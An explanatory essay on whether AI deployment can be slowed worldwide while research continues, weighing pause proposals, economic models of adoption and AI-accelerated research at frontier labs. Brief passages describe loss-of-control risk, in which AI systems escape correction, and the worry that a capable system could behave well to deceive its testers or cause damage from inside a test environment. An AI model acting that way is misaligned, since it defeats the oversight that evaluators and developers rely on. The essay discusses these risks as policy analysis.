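# Whether AI deployment can be slowed worldwide without halting research

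## What is the difference between halting research and slowing deployment?

Slowing deployment means deliberately delaying or limiting the release of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or their adoption by firms, governments and the public, while allowing research and the training of new systems to continue. Halting research means stopping the training of more capable systems, or the research that leads to them. In public debate, people often use words like "pause" without distinguishing between the two. Since July 2026, AI companies have also used the word "pacing" for deliberately slowing gains in capability without stopping them.

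People who favour slowing deployment hope to give society time to adjust while research continues. Whether rival firms and states could agree to a slowdown depends first on exactly what they would be slowing.

### Terms and parties

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. The developer runs the model over enormous amounts of text, images and practice tasks, and software adjusts the numbers after each batch to make the next output slightly better. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

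Inference means running a trained model to produce output. A single answer takes almost no computation compared with a training run, but a popular model produces billions of answers, and a model that works for hours on one task uses far more computation than one that replies in a sentence.

Compute means the chips and running time used for research or deployment. Many chips can do both, so a developer that holds a model back from customers can use the chips that would have served them to train its next model.

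The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and customers send requests to the model there, so the developer can withdraw it in an afternoon. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as a file that anyone can download and run, and nobody can recall that file once thousands of people have copied it.

Only a few companies train frontier models. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which publish the weights of many of their models. They all depend on even fewer companies for chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC relies on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own many of the data centers, rent chips to developers and resell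 access to finished models. The United States has most of the leading developers and controls exports of advanced chips, while China has the strongest competitors and is building its own chip industry. Taiwan and the Netherlands have jurisdiction over TSMC and ASML, which nobody can yet replace, and the European Union sets rules for what firms may sell in its market.

### One model from research to adoption

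A developer that wants a successor to its best model begins with research. Its staff try new designs, training methods and data on small models and keep what seems to help. Research managers decide most of this, though many of the ideas come from universities and rivals' papers. Funders could slow the work by cutting funding, governments could forbid certain experiments, and researchers could agree to withhold results. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) suggests that a journal might verify a result and announce that it exists without giving the details, so that the researchers could still claim to have been first. Even if research slowed, chips would keep improving and published results would remain available. Research is also harder for outsiders to observe than any other stage, because a useful experiment may need only a few dozen chips.

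The next stage is the large training run. The developer's leadership decides when to start it, since it ties up a big share of the company's chips, but the cloud company that rents out the data center, the chip supplier, and any state that controls the sale of the chips can also obstruct it. A rule for this stage is fairly simple to write, because it can cap the compute used in a single run. Such a cap doesn't restrict small experiments or the development of better chips. *Pause For Thought*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes a 2023 debate among people who worried about AI but disagreed about pausing it. Some of them feared a "compute overhang", in which better chips accumulate during a pause and developers then make in one jump the progress they would otherwise have made in steps.

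Once the training run is over, the developer's own staff usually get the model first. They test it for dangerous abilities and use it to write code, produce training data and run experiments for the next model. Generally, no outsider has to approve this internal use, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. The company could make its staff wait until the tests are complete, or bar them from certain uses. But a company that delays a release by six months may well use the model internally throughout the delay.

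The next stage is limited release, perhaps to security firms, government testers or a few large customers. The developer chooses who gets access, sometimes after talking to a government, and can keep the group small for as long as it is willing to give up the revenue from a wider release. Meanwhile, it continues to use the model internally and train the successor.

General release makes a model available to anyone with an account or, if its weights are open, to anyone with enough chips. The developer again decides whether to release it, cloud companies host it and sell access, and a state may require tests or a waiting period first. This is the last point at which anyone can withhold an open-weight model entirely. After that, only a shortage of chips or rules on its use will slow its spread. Delaying release does not affect earlier models, which customers keep using and learning to use better.

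A hospital board, a bank's compliance department, a ministry and an employee with a personal subscription each decide separately whether to adopt AI. A sector's regulator often has more power over adoption than the developer does, because it can reject a diagnostic tool or require a human to sign off on a loan. None of these decisions directly affects research.

In practice, training and deployment overlap. A developer trains its next model while customers pay for the current one, and their payments help fund the training. So a severe limit on adoption could reduce funding for training, even if it didn't forbid any research.

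### Where the well-known proposals act

The most famous proposal to slow AI was a limit on training. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute with 27,565 signatures by early May of that year, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The letter asked for the stop to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It did not ask for a stop to AI development in general, and it said research should turn to making existing systems safer and more accurate.

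The institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, stated more bluntly in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not cover all research, nor "the use of systems that have already been placed in the market". It suggested defining "more powerful" by a threshold of training compute. OpenAI could therefore have complied fully with the letter while selling GPT-4 worldwide.

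A developer could also have continued most of its research during the six-month pause. Alexander reports the objection that developers would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, in which case the pause would have delayed nothing. Participants in the debate roughly agreed on what a more serious pause would look like, and it too would limit training. Governments would ban models above a compute threshold. Smaller models and novel uses would remain unrestricted, or would go to a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. Governments would enforce the ban by monitoring chips at home and refusing to export them to countries that did not join.

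In 2025 the Future of Life Institute introduced another open letter, calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories. The moratorium would halt research on one class of system, with no six-month limit, and would again leave existing models in use.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI capabilities to rise more slowly, but he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

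Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, published her essay three months before the 2023 letter, when most of the people around her who worried about AI dismissed the idea of slowing it. Grace noted that some of them did think about coordinating a slowdown later, such as at deployment, but she thought serious consideration of slowing AI immediately was missing. By "slowing down" she could mean a general loss of speed, such as a fall in funding would cause, a shift of effort away from riskier kinds of work, or a halt to some kinds of work until people could be confident that they were safe. Her more boring suggestions also included lobbying for laboratories to develop shared norms on when to pause deployment.

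Whether to act now or wait until deployment is still an open question. Waiting lets people examine a real system before deciding what to do about it, and it avoids stopping research that may turn out to be harmless. But it also delays the decision until a developer has spent its money and has a finished product to sell, which is probably when restraint is hardest.

### How fast adoption moves on its own

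Slowing deployment makes most sense if deployment would otherwise be quick. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think its last stage, diffusion, is already slow. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), separates four things that people tend to lump together as AI progress. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation, in their usage, is turning those methods into products that businesses or consumers can use. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows, and it may require firms to reorganise and laws to change.

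Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's diffusion to take decades, partly because people are cautious where errors could do serious harm. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, in fields such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. More complex methods can fail in ways that testing misses. The health-software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing its predictions relied partly on doctors having already suspected the condition.

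Outside such fields, the pace of organisational change limits deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor cite electricity as a precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed in productivity statistics, because owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around the production line. Their evidence on AI shows a similar pattern. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

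Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of research matters less than people assume. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "deployment is not diffusion", using "deployment" in the narrower sense of making a capability available. A developer can now do this nearly instantly for hundreds of millions of people, but most of them then ignore the new capability. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

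The argument looks weakest for developers' internal use of their own models. A developer's staff can start using a new model without a regulator's licence, and they change their habits about as quickly as any workforce. Narayanan sets a similar limit in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), where he defends the framework unless and until some discontinuity arrives. One possible cause is recursive self-improvement, in which AI is used to build more capable AI, which then speeds up the next round.

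Recent figures partly support the claim. The main official US count comes from a Census Bureau survey sent to businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI in that survey rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then widened its question from use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function, so the later numbers form a separate series. In that series, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied.

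AI use varies widely around the average, both by firm size and by sector. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six latest surveys and got 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, compared with 21% to 24% for every size group below 50. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 39.7% for information businesses in May and around 14% for retailers.

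Other counts are much higher. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses spending data from the company Ramp, reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI. Much of the gap is probably due to differences in which firms are counted. Small businesses vastly outnumber large ones, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of Census data from the winter of 2025–26, found that 18% of firms used AI, but 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

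Many firms that have adopted AI make only limited use of it. In the same study, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

These numbers support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that most use was shallow, and less clearly their claim that use spreads slowly. A rise of seven percentage points in eleven months is much faster than factory owners adopted electricity. The figures on depth date from early 2026 or before, so they may understate what firms now hand over to AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still hold that human and organisational change, more than capability, sets the pace. They accept that slowing things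 down can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. If they are right, an agreement to slow adoption would add little in hospitals, where caution already slows it, and would matter more in software firms, where few rules limit it.

A call to "slow AI down" can therefore refer to any of five limits, each of which leaves a good deal running.

| What slows | Example of a limit | Who would have to act | What it leaves untouched |
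|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A ban on certain experiments, or a delay in publishing results | Developers, universities, funders, states | Progress in chips; the release and adoption of existing models |
| Training | A ceiling on the compute in one training run | Developers, cloud companies, chip suppliers, states | Small-scale research; progress in chips; every use of existing models |
| Internal use | A rule that staff wait for safety tests before they use a new model | The developer, or a state with power to inspect it | Research and training with older tools; customers' use of released models |
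| Release | A waiting period, or access for selected users only | Developers, cloud companies, states | Research and training; internal use of the unreleased model; adoption of models already out, including open-weight ones |
| Adoption | A licence for AI in medicine, or a requirement that a human approve each decision | Sector regulators, employers, individual users | Research, training, internal use and release; any use that the rule does not cover |

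## What would slowing deployment alone achieve?

Slowing deployment can reduce only the harms that depend on people outside the developer having a model or relying on it. Those harms include much of what people fear from AI, but only part of the risk that most concerns supporters of a research halt.

### Which risks depend on release

Withholding the best AI model from a criminal who wants help breaking into computers delays him only until he finds an adequate substitute. The delay depends on how quickly he can get one, so *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models decisions about open-weight releases, measures it separately for each actor. Defenders gain a head start if the developer gives some of them the model early. The value of that head start depends on how many defenders get access and how quickly they start using the model. Software security has a similar custom, in which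 the finder of a flaw tells the vendor first and waits for a patch before publishing. Withholding the model from everyone, including defenders, gives up most of the benefit of a head start.

Job losses come from adoption. If a model can do an accountant's work, the accountant's job is not at risk until an employer reorganises the office around the model. Releasing the model later postpones that reorganisation by at most the length of the delay. The speed at which the change spreads once it has started probably matters more to workers, and it varies a lot. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most software developers took up coding assistants within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human diagnosticians in research settings often need three to five more years for approval, integration and training.

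Failures in critical systems also arise when a hospital or power company starts to depend on a model. Extra months of testing before release would catch some faults. But Epic's sepsis tool passed the company's own tests and then missed most cases in real hospitals. Rules on what hospitals must check before relying on a tool would therefore likely prevent more failures than delaying its release.

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop them. Release increases this risk because many more copies of a system then run with access to email, money and code. But control can also be lost before release, since a developer's staff already run the system internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release because it shapes which models come next and when. Delaying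 release would not reduce the risk from internal use.

### The arithmetic of delay

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best model's score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If every developer began holding each new model back for six months, the public would get no new models for the first six months. Releases would then resume at the old rate, and the best public model would stay about 7 points behind the best internal one.

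A fixed delay makes public progress happen later but doesn't slow it. Everyone has six more months to prepare for any particular model, but the models arrive no further apart than before. If research doubles its speed, a six-month delay produces a 14-point gap between the developer's models and the public's, and the public's rate of progress also doubles six months after the developer's does.

If research continues at full speed, slowing the improvement of publicly available AI requires a growing delay between development and release. Halving the rate of improvement would mean adding six months to the delay every year, so after four years the public would be two years behind the research.

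| Research speed (points a year) | Release delay | Gap between developer and public (points) | Public progress (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Six months | 7 | 14 |
| 28 | Six months | 14 | 28 |
| 28 | Three months | 7 | 28 |
| 14 | Six months longer each year | 7 after one year, 28 after four | 7 |

Points on an index are a poor measure of danger, because a gap of 7 could reflect a new ability to find flaws in banking software or only better essays. Still, the arithmetic helps show which problems a fixed delay would help with. A fixed delay is useful for a task that can be finished, such as patching the flaws that a new model can find, but it does little for a legislature that needs two years to pass a law and faces a different technology each time it finishes.

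### Learning before adopting, or by adopting

Limits on adoption can change how fast a technology spreads. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, examines how fast a society should adopt a powerful new technology. In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Every sector using it then suffers damage in proportion to the technology's productivity, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots even after clear evidence that they harm learning.

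In the model, society starts with a guess about the chance of disaster and becomes more optimistic with each year that passes without one. The technology improves at the same rate no matter how few sectors use it, so the model comes fairly close to describing a deployment slowdown that leaves research untouched.

If damages are at least as large as the new technology's output, a sector should adopt it only when

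αQ<sub>N</sub> − Q<sub>O</sub> > μλη [ Q<sub>O</sub> / (ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) + (δ − α)Q<sub>N</sub> / (ρ − g<sub>N</sub>) ].

The left side is the sector's immediate gain from switching. Q<sub>N</sub> and Q<sub>O</sub> are the productivity of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss, which multiplies the current probability that a disaster will ever happen (μ) by the yearly rate at which it would arrive (λ), the chance that the sector could not switch back (η), and the bracket. The bracket is what a trapped sector would lose over all future years, which is the old technology's output plus the damage (δ) beyond what the new technology still produces. The growth rates g<sub>N</sub> and g<sub>O</sub> and the discount rate ρ convert those future losses into a present value.

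Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and a 50% chance that a sector is stuck. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output. The old and new technologies start out equally productive, the old one grows by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. If the new one grows by 2.6% a year, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. When these values are put into the condition, no sector should adopt the new technology for roughly the first 18 years. Adoption then rises from about 3% of sectors in year 20 to 29% in year 30 and 78% in year 40.

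A technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly. At 3.8% growth, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The first sectors switch earlier, after about nine years, but only 14% have switched by year 30. Faster growth means larger damages if things go wrong. It also means less is lost by waiting, because output that grows almost as fast as society discounts it is worth nearly as much later as now. In sectors where damages are small compared with output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption, though still in steps.

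Private firms would deploy AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also deploy it in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, so the most harmful use might come first. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each sector would correct this. Where that is impractical, a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors is still better than leaving firms unregulated. A general release delay is much cruder because it also delays AI in harmless sectors.

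The 40 and 60 years are best taken as illustrations. The model works only if the new technology grows more slowly than the discount rate, here 4% a year, which rules out the explosive growth that some people expect from AI. In the model, the disaster also comes at the same time, and society learns of it just as quickly, whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, disputes that last assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He calls it "lab learning". It suits drugs and building materials, which can be tested before anyone depends on them, but it works poorly when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A school can't find out in a laboratory whether pupils with chatbots will lose motivation or gain a patient tutor. *Learning about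 potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument in Economic Policy, gives misinformation and the replacement of workers as further examples.

In each of the two periods in Gans's model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI. Adoption brings a benefit but may also cause damage that exceeds it. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the level of adoption, from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

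Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, that the damage would be 3 if AI proves harmful, and that the planner gives the second period 90% of the weight of the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below one third. If the planner can learn from use and reverse adoption, that threshold rises to about 49%. At a 45% probability of harm, for example, full adoption has an expected loss of 0.35 in the first period. But there is a 55% chance that AI proves safe and yields another 1 in the second period, which is worth 0.495 today (0.55 × 0.9) and outweighs the loss.

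If adoption is irreversible, the planner must keep whatever was adopted in the first period. At 45%, the best choice is not to adopt. At 35%, it is to adopt at a little under half scale and watch what happens. At 30%, a planner who cannot learn from adoption would adopt fully, while one who can would start at about 60%. Learning by doing therefore makes optimists slower and some pessimists faster when adoption is hard to undo. When adoption is easy to undo, learning by doing only speeds it up.

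Gans's account is better for schools, workplaces and social media. For cyberattacks and weapons, Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption seems closer to the truth, because testers can learn much about what an AI model can do to a network without releasing it to the public, and one failed experiment may do great harm. The two positions also overlap. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest trials in a few sectors as a subject for future work, and in a commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans recommends small-scale experiments and ways to make adoption more reversible.

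Gans's argument does count against a blanket release delay. If harms surface only in use, a six-month hold delays their discovery by six months. By then the developer's best model is 7 points further on and may have the same fault.

### Fast development, then a pause

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start the debate on AI risk, favors combining fast research with delayed deployment. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when people alive today should want superintelligence launched if they care about how long and how well they will live. He leaves future generations out of the analysis.

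Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching would then raise average life expectancy as long as the probability that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

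Since a launch can be delayed, Bostrom next lets the risk fall over time as safety research advances. But people die during the delay, about 2.5% of them each year if they have 40 years left on average. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone and safety work cuts that risk by a tenth every year. Waiting one year then lowers the risk by about two percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, but a fifth of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the gain and loss nearly balance and the best wait is only eight months. If the starting risk is 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%.

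In a more detailed version, the rate of safety progress changes once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Bostrom does not define the term exactly, but it usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people can. He expects a "safety windfall" then, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In his scenarios, risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first three to four months, then 25% for a year, and much more slowly afterwards.

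In one scenario from the web edition of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, AGI is five years away and risk falls by 5% a year until then. The best pause after AGI arrives is 3.6 months if the initial risk was 5%, about nine months if it was 20%, and 1.3 years if it was 50%. Even at 99%, it is under six years. If people can also speed up the research, the best plan for an initial risk of 20% or 50% is to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which means launching 3.7 years earlier than with no intervention.

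People do better with a rule about which tests a system must pass than with a fixed launch date. Bostrom also considers a developer that doesn't know how dangerous its system is and regards seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. In the same five-year scenario, regular tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and people still do better despite a slightly higher risk.

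These numbers depend heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the acceptable risk in the simple choice would drop from 97% to 33%. Discounting also matters when safety work is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, a discount rate of 3% a year changes the best decision from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. A commenter on the forum LessWrong predicted that readers would remember this metaphor and forget how many moral and practical problems the calculation assumes away. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances, though Bostrom writes that the analysis does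 not imply any particular policy. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations as part of the harm would presumably accept far less risk and wait far longer.

Bostrom's models also assume that the catastrophe can happen only at launch, and this assumption matters more for a deployment slowdown. It means that a system that researchers study for a year before launch poses no danger during that year, however capable it is. His pause would also come before both "maximum scaleup" and general deployment, so it would delay some of the system's growth as well as its release. The paper supports a delay at the end of development, under good containment, more than it supports withholding a model from customers while its developer uses it freely to build the next one.

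### Does capability pile up?

A deployment slowdown avoids the compute overhang that opponents of a training pause warn about, because developers keep using new chips as they arrive. But developers can accumulate finished capabilities that the public has never used. Joe Carlsmith, a writer on AI risk who works at Anthropic, lists an overhang that harms "a civilization that hasn't adapted" among the dangers of restraint. Bostrom likewise fears that people would miss the chance to learn from weaker systems first.

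Little unreleased progress builds up under a fixed six-month delay, because the public still gets every model in order and is never more than six months of research behind. But if states froze all releases for two years while research continued at its present speed, lifting the freeze could release 28 points of progress at once, or 56 if research had doubled its speed. The same jump could follow if an agreement collapsed and every developer rushed to release what it had.

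Slowing the public's progress while research runs at full speed requires a release delay that grows each year. Halving the public's rate for four years leaves 28 points of progress unreleased. People can then stay permanently behind, catch up faster than they would have moved without the delay, or slow the research. I doubt any release schedule avoids this choice.

Limits on adoption also build up unused capability, but with less risk of a sudden change. The models are already public, so researchers and early users can study them, and hospitals and banks adopt them at different times. Adoption could still rise quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree on whether the lag between capability and use will last, and that organisations may rush to adopt AI once they see rivals gain from it.

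A long release delay with unlimited internal use gives a few companies better tools than every government, rival and critic outside. Quintin Pope, a participant in the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten summarized, thought the greatest danger from AI was that it would concentrate power in dictators or corporations. Some companies may prefer to keep their models internal. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to do so with models capable of AI research, and only a fifth expected public release.

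### What delay costs, and whether anyone would use the time

About 170,000 people die every day, by Bostrom's figure, or some 31 million in six months. Only deaths that the delayed model would have prevented count against the delay, and these would probably be few at first. Bostrom doubts that AI short of full AGI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients. But if AI eventually cures a common cancer, and the delay made every step towards the cure six months late, the cure could have saved patients who died of that cancer in those six months.

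Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants to slow the technology, which at least suggests that someone can take the harm of delayed cures seriously and think the delay is justified.

A slowdown limited to deployment can avoid part of this loss. Medical researchers could have early access while the general public waits, and hospitals would adopt slowly anyway. The loss is more immediate for people who could use a better model the day it came out, such as programmers, pupils without a tutor, or a small charity defending its computers. Bostrom adds that delay most hurts the old, the sick and the poor, who have less time to wait or less to lose.

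Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how people use the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the risk.

The argument that slowing AI gives safety researchers more time applies to slower gains in capability, not to later releases. If a developer delays release but finishes its next model on the same date, researchers trying to control that model have had no extra time. They gain only if the developer moves staff and chips from the next training run to safety work during the delay, which a release delay does not require.

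Slowing deployment alone would mainly give time to people outside AI companies, such as security teams, regulators, schools and employers. They could easily waste it. A ministry can't prepare for a model it has never seen, and an employer told only to expect something better in six months would probably do nothing. Bostrom also warns of "safety theater", rules that create paperwork without reducing the real dangers. A delay seems most likely to help when the people who must prepare get the model early and have a specific task to finish, such as fixing the flaws it finds in a payment system.

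### The case for a halt, and the case against any slowdown

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* Bostrom sets out to answer, want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms. They think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. On that view, keeping a finished system from customers for six months would not help, because the danger comes from creating it.

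Supporters of a total stop in the 2023 debate gave two reasons why licensing deployment might fail, even with strict testing before release. A sufficiently capable system might behave well to deceive its testers, or it might be able to do serious damage from inside the test environment. Carlsmith, who thinks safety research is still worth doing, argues more generally that if there are realistic cases in which humanity survives only by holding AI back, then refusing ever to do so amounts to planning to die in those cases.

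This is a strong argument if one accepts its premise about how hard such systems are to control. It gives no reason to oppose slower adoption, since a hospital that is cautious about using AI does not hasten superintelligence. It does imply that a deployment agreement could do harm if governments treated it as a substitute for limits on training. One weakness of a halt is that it would have to cover smaller computers each year, because training methods keep getting more efficient and ordinary chips keep improving. Even its defenders in 2023 mostly hoped only for a delay of decades.

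Nora Belrose, who opposes any slowdown, argued in the same debate that work on making AI behave as intended was going well, largely because researchers had real models to experiment on. She thought research before such models existed had produced dead ends that still confused the field. She predicted that a pause would push work towards less careful laboratories and countries, and that firms would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. Matthew Barnett, another opponent, added that temporary bans tend to become permanent. Bostrom describes how this could happen unintentionally, with people deciding "not today" each time the launch date arrives.

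Scott Alexander, who wrote the summary, estimated about a 20% chance that AI would destroy the world, but more than a 50% chance that the next hundred years would end in extinction or severe decline if AI were never developed. He still favoured short, carefully chosen pauses, and his estimate is a much stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a six-month wait for a new model.

Much of Belrose's case is also weaker against a limit on deployment alone. Researchers inside the companies would keep their models, and cautious laboratories wouldn't have to stop their work while careless ones continued. Her points about loopholes and migration still apply. A firm could sell a frontier model's work as a service and claim that it had released nothing, and customers would turn to whichever country or open-weight developer released first. The opponents' best remaining argument is Gans's,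 that people learn how AI affects schools, jobs and public debate by using it, and learn sooner if they start sooner.

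## Does the distinction hold when AI does the research?

Research and deployment are harder to separate when a finished model is a research tool as well as a product, as it is at the leading AI companies. Staff use their newest model to help build its successor, and they can start before any customer has access. Limiting release does not affect this internal use. If an agreement also limits internal use, it slows research, even if it calls the measure a limit on deployment.

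### How an unreleased model helps build the next one

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, run the machines and oversee the training. Researchers choose experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. New models can now help with most of this work.

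Suppose a developer finishes a model in January but doesn't release it until July. Its staff first use copies of the model to speed up the software that trains models, so that they get more training out of the same chips. Anthropic tests each new Claude model on a small version of this job, in which it has to speed up the code that trains a tiny AI model without breaking the code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Real training runs speed up by far less than 52 times, because the result depends heavily on how slow the original code is.

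Other copies run experiments. When a researcher suggests a new training method, the model writes the code, trains some small test models and compares them. Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

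The January model can also produce training data for its successor, such as practice tasks and worked solutions. When the large training run begins, the model helps keep it going. Favaro and Clark describe a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic. Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours, work that would normally take two or three days.

If a model finished in January doesn't reach customers until July, its successor may by then be nearly ready to help develop the model after that. This work doesn't require customers, and the delay may even speed it up by freeing chips for experiments.

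Some models never reach customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding, data generation and "agentic" work, meaning long tasks a model carries out by itself. Anthropic called it an exploratory version and had no plans to release it, so a rule about release dates would not have affected how staff used it.

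### How much faster is the research?

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Favaro and Clark accept that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could have without any AI. Staff were already benefiting from the model before Anthropic announced it in April.

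Such polls are weak evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and criticised its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR had also found that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up.

More code does not necessarily mean faster progress. If programming is half of a project and becomes ten times as fast, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half still takes as long. Anthropic's engineers already struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Choosing what to work on may be a harder bottleneck. Favaro and Clark asked Claude what to do next at 129 points where a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, rated the suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 cases where the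 researcher had chosen well, it rated Claude's suggestion better only about 20% of the time.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, thinks the coding figures suggest a helpful tool rather than "a great leap". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* also notes that Anthropic published its account days after filing confidentially to go public, when impressive claims about its models could help it.

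Google DeepMind's experience supports the sceptics. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but in October 2026 the lab reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had kept rising steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment.

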